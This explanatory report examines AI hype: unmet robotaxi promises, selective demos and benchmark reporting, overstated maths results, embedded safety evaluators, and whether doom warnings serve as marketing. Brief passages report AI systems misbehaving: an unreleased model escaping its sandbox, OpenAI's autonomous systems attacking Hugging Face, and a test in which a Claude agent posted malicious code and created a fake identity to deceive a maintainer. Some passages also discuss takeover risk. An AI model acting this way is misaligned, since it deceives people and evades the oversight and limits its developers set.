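One explanation is that investors ignore the unmet promises. Many of Tesla's shareholders are private individuals who admire Musk. People who doubt him can invest elsewhere, and betting against Tesla has brought heavy losses for much of the period, so doubters have had little influence on the share price.

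The other explanation is that investors know the dates are unreliable and are paying for a chance of an enormous success. Suppose Tesla would be worth $400 billion without driverless cars and $5 trillion if it dominated them. A price of $1.68 trillion would then imply about a 28% chance of success. If success were worth $10 trillion, the implied chance would be about 13%, so the chance is small only if the prize is vast. Like the venture capitalists who back a founder with a 5% chance, such investors can be sensible and still expect to be disappointed most of the time.

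These investors should still care about delays if they had believed the dates. At a required return of 10% a year, a one-year delay cuts the value of the driverless business by about 9%, or more than $100 billion in the first example. So if a promise from Musk raises the share price, investors believe the date, and if it doesn't, they have probably discounted it.

Investors seem to discount Musk's promises about self-driving cars, judging by Tesla's share price on a few days. In October 2024, Musk unveiled the Cybercab and promised unsupervised driving in Texas and California the following year, and the shares fell almost 9% the next day. They rose about 8% on the first trading day after the Austin service opened in June 2025. On the day of the 99% statement, they closed almost unchanged and slipped 0.4% in late trading. Three days are too small a sample to be conclusive, and other news also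 affects the price, but these moves are consistent with investors responding more to taxis on the road than to promised dates.

If that is right, investors do not punish Musk for missing a date because they never believed it. But Tesla has sold FSD since 2016 to buyers who relied on his word that it would become driverless, and some of them have sued. In its report of the 99% forecast, trend adds that Musk is known for ambitious predictions that Tesla later fails to meet.

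In November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Its targets, Kothari notes, include a million robotaxis in operation, the number Musk had promised for 2020. He earns each block of shares only if Tesla meets an operating target like this one and also reaches a higher market value. He can't meet an operating target with a forecast, though a forecast that investors believed could help raise the market value.

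## How do claims made at product launches hold up under outside testing?

A company has less room to exaggerate at a product launch than in a speech about 2030, because anyone can test the product on the day it goes on sale. A company that fakes its product may also end up in court. But a launch can mislead people without any false statements, because the company decides what to show, which tests to run and which results to publish.

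### Misleading without lying

The simplest way to exaggerate a product's abilities is to edit the demonstration. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat aloud with a man while he drew a duck. Google told Bloomberg that it had in fact given the model still images and typed prompts. In a note below the video, Google disclosed only that it had shortened the delays and the answers. A Google advertisement for the February 2025 Super Bowl showed Gemini writing a cheese shop's description of Gouda. The Verge found that the same text had been on the shop's website since 2020, before Gemini existed.

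A company can also choose a favourable benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or a favourable part of one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Anthropic had announced 74.5% for its newest model two days earlier. OpenAI said in a note that it had run only the 477 problems it had validated on its own computers. Its score would be about 71.5% if the other 23 were counted as failures and 76% if they were counted as successes. Readers therefore could not tell from the published figures which model was better.

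Companies can also test many versions of a model and publish the best score. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced a score there that put its Llama 4 Maverick model in second place. The announcement mentioned that the score came from an "experimental chat version", and the version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. Shivalika Singh and colleagues then reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. If all 27 had been equally good and luck typically moved a score up or down by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, even though Meta had measured it honestly.

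Finally, a model may have seen the test questions or answers during training. Language models learn from text on the web, where people post benchmark problems and solutions, so developers can include them in the training data by accident. In 2025, Microsoft researchers checked for signs of this using bugs from SWE-bench. They gave models the description of each bug, but not the program, and asked which file needed fixing. The best models named the right file 76% of the time, compared with 53% for bugs from projects outside the benchmark. The models had evidently memorised something about the SWE-bench projects, though they might have done so even if the projects had never been used in a benchmark.

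### GPT-5

OpenAI's executives had been raising expectations for GPT-5 for over a year. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the company's next generation of models would have "PhD-level" intelligence for specific tasks. Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of OpenAI's main backer, Microsoft, hinted that GPT-5 would be vastly better than GPT-4, according to Marcus in *Promises are cheap*. In July 2025 Sam Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that the model had answered a question he couldn't understand, and that this made him feel useless. The night before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in Star Wars.

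At the GPT-5 launch, Altman said that using the model felt like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. He also said that it couldn't keep learning after its release, an ability he called important for AGI.

GPT-5's first day went badly. Viewers noticed that one of OpenAI's bar charts had a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. GPT-5 was supposed to choose between a quick model and a slower, more careful one, but a fault in how it chose made it seem "way dumber", Altman said. OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning, and it restored one for paying users after complaints. A week later Altman told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

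Independent testers described GPT-5 more accurately than the charts or the complaints did. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on all the leading models, put GPT-5 only a point or two ahead of o3 and of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, Grok 4 scored about 16% and GPT-5 about 10%.

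Marcus concludes that the improvement was far more modest than Scott had suggested. That is true if GPT-5 is compared with o3, but Scott compared it with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. METR estimated that GPT-4 could handle tasks of only about five minutes, so GPT-5 handled tasks more than 20 times as long. People who had used the several models OpenAI released in between saw only the last part of that improvement.

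Altman's remark about a PhD-level expert was still an exaggeration. GPT-5 knew more facts than any one person with a doctorate, but a doctorate takes years of work, and GPT-5 failed about half of the tasks that would take a skilled programmer a little over two hours.

### A device that few people kept

Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, was far less able to recover from a bad launch. In November 2023 it presented the AI Pin, a small screenless computer that people wore on their clothes and spoke to. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. Humane had raised about $230 million from investors including Altman, and hoped to sell 100,000 Pins in the first year. Time magazine had already named the Pin one of the best inventions of 2023, while noting that the magazine's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, were investors in Humane.

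In its launch video, Humane's AI Pin recommended Australia and East Timor for viewing the solar eclipse of April 2024, but the eclipse crossed Mexico, the United States and Canada. When customers and reviewers received the device that month, they found it slow, prone to overheating and often wrong. Marques Brownlee, a popular technology reviewer on YouTube, called it the worst product he had ever reviewed.

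The Verge obtained internal sales data showing that customers returned more Pins than they bought between May and August 2024. By August customers still had about 7,000, or 7% of the first year's target. Humane said the report contained inaccuracies but did not publish its own figures. In February 2025 HP bought most of Humane's technology for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. Ten days after announcing the sale, Humane disconnected the Pins from its servers, though it said they could still report their battery level. Only customers who had bought a Pin in the previous 90 days could get a refund.

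Buyers judged Humane's AI Pin within months because they could compare it with their phones and return it, but they had no similar remedy for the claims that had persuaded them to order it.

### Ten old solutions and 722 new manuscripts

MIT Technology Review's *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (December 2025) listed scientific discoveries among the things that the heads of AI companies had promised but failed to deliver. Two months earlier, OpenAI's staff had given critics a good example.

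The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that listed 1,103 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in October 2025, according to Sherwood News. An OpenAI researcher first posted a modest message about GPT-5's skill at searching the literature. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes what happened next. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to 10 problems "listed as open" and partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, turned this into "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which he said had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

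Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). On his site, "open" meant only that he was unaware of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post, as did his colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had made a similar claim. Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 had found only existing solutions.

Sellke's wording was accurate, and the error came from replacing "listed as open" with "previously unsolved". Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, so OpenAI had a good result before Weil exaggerated it. The correction came quickly because the one person who knew exactly what "open" meant on the site happened to see the post.

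OpenAI was more careful in February 2026, when it published its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. After hearing from experts, it said that at least five attempts were probably correct and that another, which it had been confident about, was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that such proofs are hard to check because they are long arguments in specialised fields, which only experts can judge. Later that year an OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* still cited Weil's post as a reason for scrutiny.

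By August 2026 OpenAI had released ten new results, each with a proof in Lean, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Lean is a language in which an author writes out every step of a proof, and a small program accepts or rejects each one. Mathematicians therefore didn't have to trust OpenAI or read every line. They had to check only that each theorem, as written in Lean, was the one OpenAI claimed to have proved. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

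OpenAI's next release included the number of problems attempted. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, or about 9%, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A hidden failure count matters less for proofs than for benchmark scores, because the best of 27 scores is partly luck, while a correct proof is correct however many other attempts failed. The count still matters to a mathematician who wonders whether the model will solve the next problem.

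When OpenAI released 722 AI math manuscripts, it warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The next day it withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign, which invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Three is a tiny share of 722, but nobody could have read most of the papers in a day.

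People still have to read the results that have no Lean proof. OpenAI estimated that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while an expert may need days or weeks to check a long proof, so these manuscripts can pile up much faster than anyone can judge them.

Lean would have caught the wrong sign but not Weil's mistake, because the ten Erdős solutions of 2025 were true theorems and Lean can't check whether someone has already published a proof. Deciding whether a result is new or important still takes people like Bloom, who know the field.

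### Who checks the claims now

Few launch claims can be proved, so most have to be checked by outside testers. Benchmarking firms such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI run their own tests rather than copy the developer's figures. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems compiled by Epoch. Epoch tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025 and measured about 10%. Epoch did not accuse OpenAI of lying, because Epoch had since changed the problem set and OpenAI had announced results from a version that used more computing power and was stronger than the one it sold.

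Outside testing firms are not fully independent either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see most of its problems, but Epoch disclosed the funding only after OpenAI announced o3. Testing firms can also evaluate only the models that companies release or lend them.

The safety tester METR also had relatively little time with o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini before their release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged a broader set of outside tests, including for deception and hacking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late in any case. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the problem had arisen early in development.

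In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman followed with a promise of "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Another person told Reuters that the information the companies want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

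Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff now had employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company. Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment, and Anthropic can require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

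On 5 November, METR published its first assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, after holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data over 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

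Anthropic's public claim about how much AI was speeding up its research was more modest than its private one. In August the company said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Companies usually gain from making their AI sound powerful, but a higher figure would have meant reaching one of Anthropic's own early-warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. METR could point out the difference only because it had access to the private version.

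OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with four organisations, which OpenAI lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises their work as they and OpenAI describe it.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
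| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and OpenAI's monitoring | Not stated |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* both describe their agreements as pilots, and evaluators get less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that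 no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The rules on publication also favour the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised in September. He is least impressed by the arrangement with Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks it looks like contract work.

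Both companies choose their own evaluators, who study safety rather than advertising claims. If OpenAI overstates how well its next model writes code, benchmarking firms and customers will probably find out before Apollo's four months are over.

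## Are warnings about AI's dangers also a form of promotion?

Most companies tell customers that their products are safe, but some leaders and researchers at AI companies say theirs could kill everyone. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote in a widely shared post that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, supported him and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next ten years at more than 10%. Several writers replied that such warnings are marketing, whatever the speakers intend.

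### How a warning can sell a product

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, described "criti-hype" in an essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*, according to Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Criti-hype is criticism or warning that assumes a technology is as powerful as advertised, and so helps to promote it. For example, a critic who accuses a social network of controlling its users' minds is agreeing with its sales staff about how well its advertising works. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", and applies it to people inside AI companies.

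Some critics see warnings about AI's dangers as promotion because they imply that the technology is powerful. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) says that a technology able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". AI labs need so much capital that they have to persuade investors they are selling something extraordinary. The warnings also bring free publicity. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that stories of "rogue" AI agents attract the press and impress investors.

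Fear can also help AI labs recruit. Seymour describes an argument that the danger of AI is a reason for engineers to join a lab, because worse people will build AI if conscientious people don't. He notes that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to Google's DeepMind.

Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost $20 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) says the public can no longer tell whether a new "catastrophe" is real or a company is about to list on the stock market.

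The timing of events in 2026 gave critics more grounds for suspicion. Coxon resigned about two months before Anthropic's flotation. In the same month Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) points out that OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position might welcome a reason to train less, because it could use the chips to serve customers.

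Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the existential risk of AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that alarmist claims win attention, political power and venture capital, and distract regulators from harms AI already causes. But they studied the papers' assumptions and did not measure any effect on investment. They also collected the papers in September 2024, before most of the incidents that people now cite as evidence of danger.

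The critics mostly infer the effect of warnings from the companies' incentives. Researchers could now test that effect more directly by measuring how Anthropic's shares move when one of its leaders issues a new warning, as they can measure how shares moved after Jensen Huang's remark about quantum computers.

The critics don't all accuse the speakers of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, Serazio writes that the sales pitch works "intentional or not", and Jones accepts that a rogue AI might build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They object to the promotional effect of the warnings, which even a sincere and accurate warning could have.

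### What the charge leaves out

People worried about AI long before there were AI companies to promote. In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI. The fear therefore led to the company, which counts against the idea that labs invented the danger to sell products but supports Seymour's point that fear helped them attract founders and money.

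Some people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become smarter than people. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists no AI labs among the sponsors. Hinton's independence is a reason to believe that he is sincere, but he can still be wrong, and his prediction about radiologists had the wrong date.

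Paul Christiano, who gave the lectures, has a more complicated position. He developed the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Field describes him as "formerly of OpenAI", but Wells (2026) notes in *Driverless* that he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Christiano began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would have no more success than one trying to stop the American military.

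A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This seems an odd way to promote OpenAI, since he is asking the company to stop improving its product.

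Coxon gave up his job, although employees who leave such companies can often keep shares they have already earned. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects his forecast but values his testimony. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could report what his colleagues believed, but that doesn't make him an authority on whether they are right.

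Alarm can also hurt the companies. Most American adults already think AI is developing too fast, and frightened voters may demand rules that the labs dislike. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers test their largest models for catastrophic risks and exposed them to lawsuits. It would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared small rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. The three companies' opposition is hard to reconcile with a plan to use fear to obtain regulation, at least of this kind.

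A claim can benefit the speaker and still be true. A locksmith who warns of burglaries hopes to sell locks, but the warning can still be checked against police records. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, both critics of the AI industry, argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that dismissing talk of doom as advertising "falls woefully short" of explaining what is happening.

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and a lab that profits from alarm would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The lab's warning is then weak evidence for the danger and should raise the listener's estimate only to about 14%. A warning from someone who would issue it 50% of the time if the danger were real and only 5% of the time if it were not should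 raise the estimate to about 53%.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with a page of plausible text. It released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right, but many headlines mentioned only an AI too dangerous to release.

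OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November, after outside researchers had studied how people might misuse it. The company said then that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size. Two researchers from Brown University had meanwhile built their own model of the same size with about $50,000 of computing, so withholding GPT-2 could not have kept the technology from a determined group for long.

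Machine-written deception became widespread only with later, better models. GPT-2's writing tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. In 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations from using its models, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using them. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 described real dangers, but the model was too weak to cause much harm.

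The warning brought GPT-2 far more attention than a new language model usually received in 2019. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. That sequence fits the critics' claim that the warning was promotion, but Microsoft could also see how good the model was, and nobody can tell from the dates whether the publicity or the model's quality mattered more. OpenAI lost little revenue by delaying the full model's release because it had no commercial product.

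### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and called it a leap in the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own programs first, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden", in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*

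The British government's AI Security Institute was among the outsiders who got to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, and that it did much better than earlier models at simulated multi-step cyberattacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

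In June, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and separated the two skills in Anthropic's claim, finding flaws and exploiting them. An attacker needs both. Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, that a program will accept more data than it has room for. Exploiting it means working out which data will crash the program or make it run the attacker's commands.

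Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks for exploiting flaws into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. People who had said the two models were equally good were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or using tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

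The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. The increase does not prove a leap in the models' abilities, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and searching much harder turns up more flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and thought its main advantages were that it usually raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered.

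Later evidence suggests that finding flaws has become easier than fixing them. On Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although maintainers may have fixed others that the list did not yet show.

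Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded worldwide by mid-November, and that VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled. These figures cover all software and all AI models, so they can't show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

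Anthropic's warning was therefore partly right at the time, unlike OpenAI's in 2019. Anthropic also gave up some sales for it. The delay lasted about two months, until June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a similar model for general use with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. But the free credits went to companies such as Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare, which are also the kind of customers Anthropic wants.

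### Judging a warning

The two releases suggest three questions to ask about any warning: whether it includes a claim that people can check, whether outsiders can check it, and whether the speaker gives something up to act on it. The table applies these questions to the two releases and to three warnings from autumn 2026.

| Warning | What people can check | Who can check it | Cost to the speaker |
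|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2 | Whether people misuse it for spam and fake news | Anyone, after the full release | Nine months' delay, with no product to sell |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | How well it finds and exploits flaws | A government institute and selected companies, then others from published results | About two months of general sales, plus free credits |
| Hubinger on extinction | Nothing soon | Nobody | Little, since he kept his job |
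| Christiano on a takeover | The evidence he cites, but not the 10% | Outside security researchers, in part | Possible friction with OpenAI |
| Altman and Brockman on limits | A model's score, once there is a limit | Not settled | OpenAI's training pause in September |

A warning that does badly in the table may still be true. A year without a takeover wouldn't refute Christiano's 10%. If the annual risk stayed at 10%, the chance of a takeover within three years would be about 27%, which fits his phrase "a high risk". Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in ten years is equivalent to more than about 1% a year. The two estimates may be compatible, since people could survive a takeover, but the gap shows how imprecise such estimates are.

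Christiano's evidence is easier to check than his forecast. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the internal systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. In Toronto he described a test by the AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then created a second identity to persuade the person in charge that the code was reasonable. The companies and the institute can confirm or dispute these events, and listeners can judge whether they justify his alarm.

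On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that they would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of what happens to them. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next piece of text. A perplexity of four means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words, so lower is better.

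OpenAI could meet the first condition in the table by naming a number. However, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to labs that didn't. Outsiders would also need access to unreleased models to measure their perplexity.

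OpenAI has accepted some competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, and Altman and Brockman say this came "at a real competitive cost". Siddiqui's point about scarce computing power is a reason to doubt how much this pause set OpenAI back. Keeping to a limit while its rivals went past it would be a much harder test, and Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

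Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have changed their position since 2023. That year, in *Governance of superintelligence*, they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would require something like a global surveillance regime. The new proposal depends on an agreement among the labs and leaves open how anyone would detect a lab that secretly broke it.

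## When does an exaggerated claim about AI break the law?

A company can exaggerate what its AI will do and miss every deadline it set without breaking the law. American courts are much stricter with claims about the present than with claims about the future, and they mostly ignore claims too vague to check. The audience also matters, because investors and customers have different legal protections.

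### One claim in three versions

Suppose a founder is trying to sell shares in a start-up whose shopping app is meant to place orders by itself. The founder might say "our app runs without human help", "our AI is revolutionary" or "it will be autonomous next year". Most American fraud cases over shares are brought under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. In connection with buying or selling shares, the rule forbids false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out.

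A founder who says "Our app runs without human help" is making a claim about the present that can be checked against the company's records. If workers in a call centre are placing the orders, the claim is false. A court would also ask whether it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. This claim is material because software can handle ten times as many orders at little extra cost and a call centre can't. The founder must also have known that the claim was false or been reckless about whether it was true. Investors who sue must prove that they relied on the claim and lost money because of it, but the SEC doesn't have to. Under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, the SEC can act even when a company obtained money through a false statement that was merely careless.

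"Our AI is revolutionary" is puffery, a boast that can't be disproved and is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, so it would not normally support a legal case. But "our AI" implies that the company has an AI and owns it. A founder who has no AI, or who rents someone else's, may still be misleading investors.

"It will be autonomous next year" is a forward-looking statement. Under a 1995 federal law, an investor's lawsuit over such a statement fails if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful, specific warnings, for example that the app still can't get through the payment page on many sites. A general remark that results may differ is not enough, and neither is a warning that something could go wrong when it already has. The lawsuit also fails if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Because either defence is enough by itself,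 the federal appeals court that covers California has held that good warnings protect a forecast whatever the speaker privately believed.

This protection would not help the start-up's founder, because it covers only companies that file regular reports with the SEC. It also excludes statements made in an initial public offering, and it doesn't bind the SEC or criminal prosecutors. Still, a start-up's forecast isn't fraud just because it fails. Whoever brings the case has to show that the founder didn't believe it, or that it contained a false claim about the present, as in "the AI already handles 95% of orders, so it will be autonomous next year".

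A company can also make a false statement of fact with a video. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes how the electric-truck maker Nikola showed a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill. Nikola settled with the SEC for $125 million without admitting or denying the findings. Prosecutors also charged its founder, Trevor Milton, whom President Trump pardoned in March 2025.

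### What the SEC has punished

The SEC announced its first AI washing cases in March 2024 and has applied the same long-standing rules since. The table lists the main cases. Companies that settled neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and the entries for Joonko and Nate are allegations.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities say was true | Money raised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
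| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would "make it big" | It did not have the AI it described | Not stated | $225,000 penalty, 2024 |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | Not stated | $175,000 penalty, 2024 |
| Joonko | It had over 100 customers and over $1 million in revenue | The founder lied about both | At least $21 million | Civil and criminal charges against the founder, 2024 |
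| Presto Automation | Its voice system eliminated human order taking | People entered most of the orders | About $59 million | Order to stop violating the law, no penalty, 2025 |
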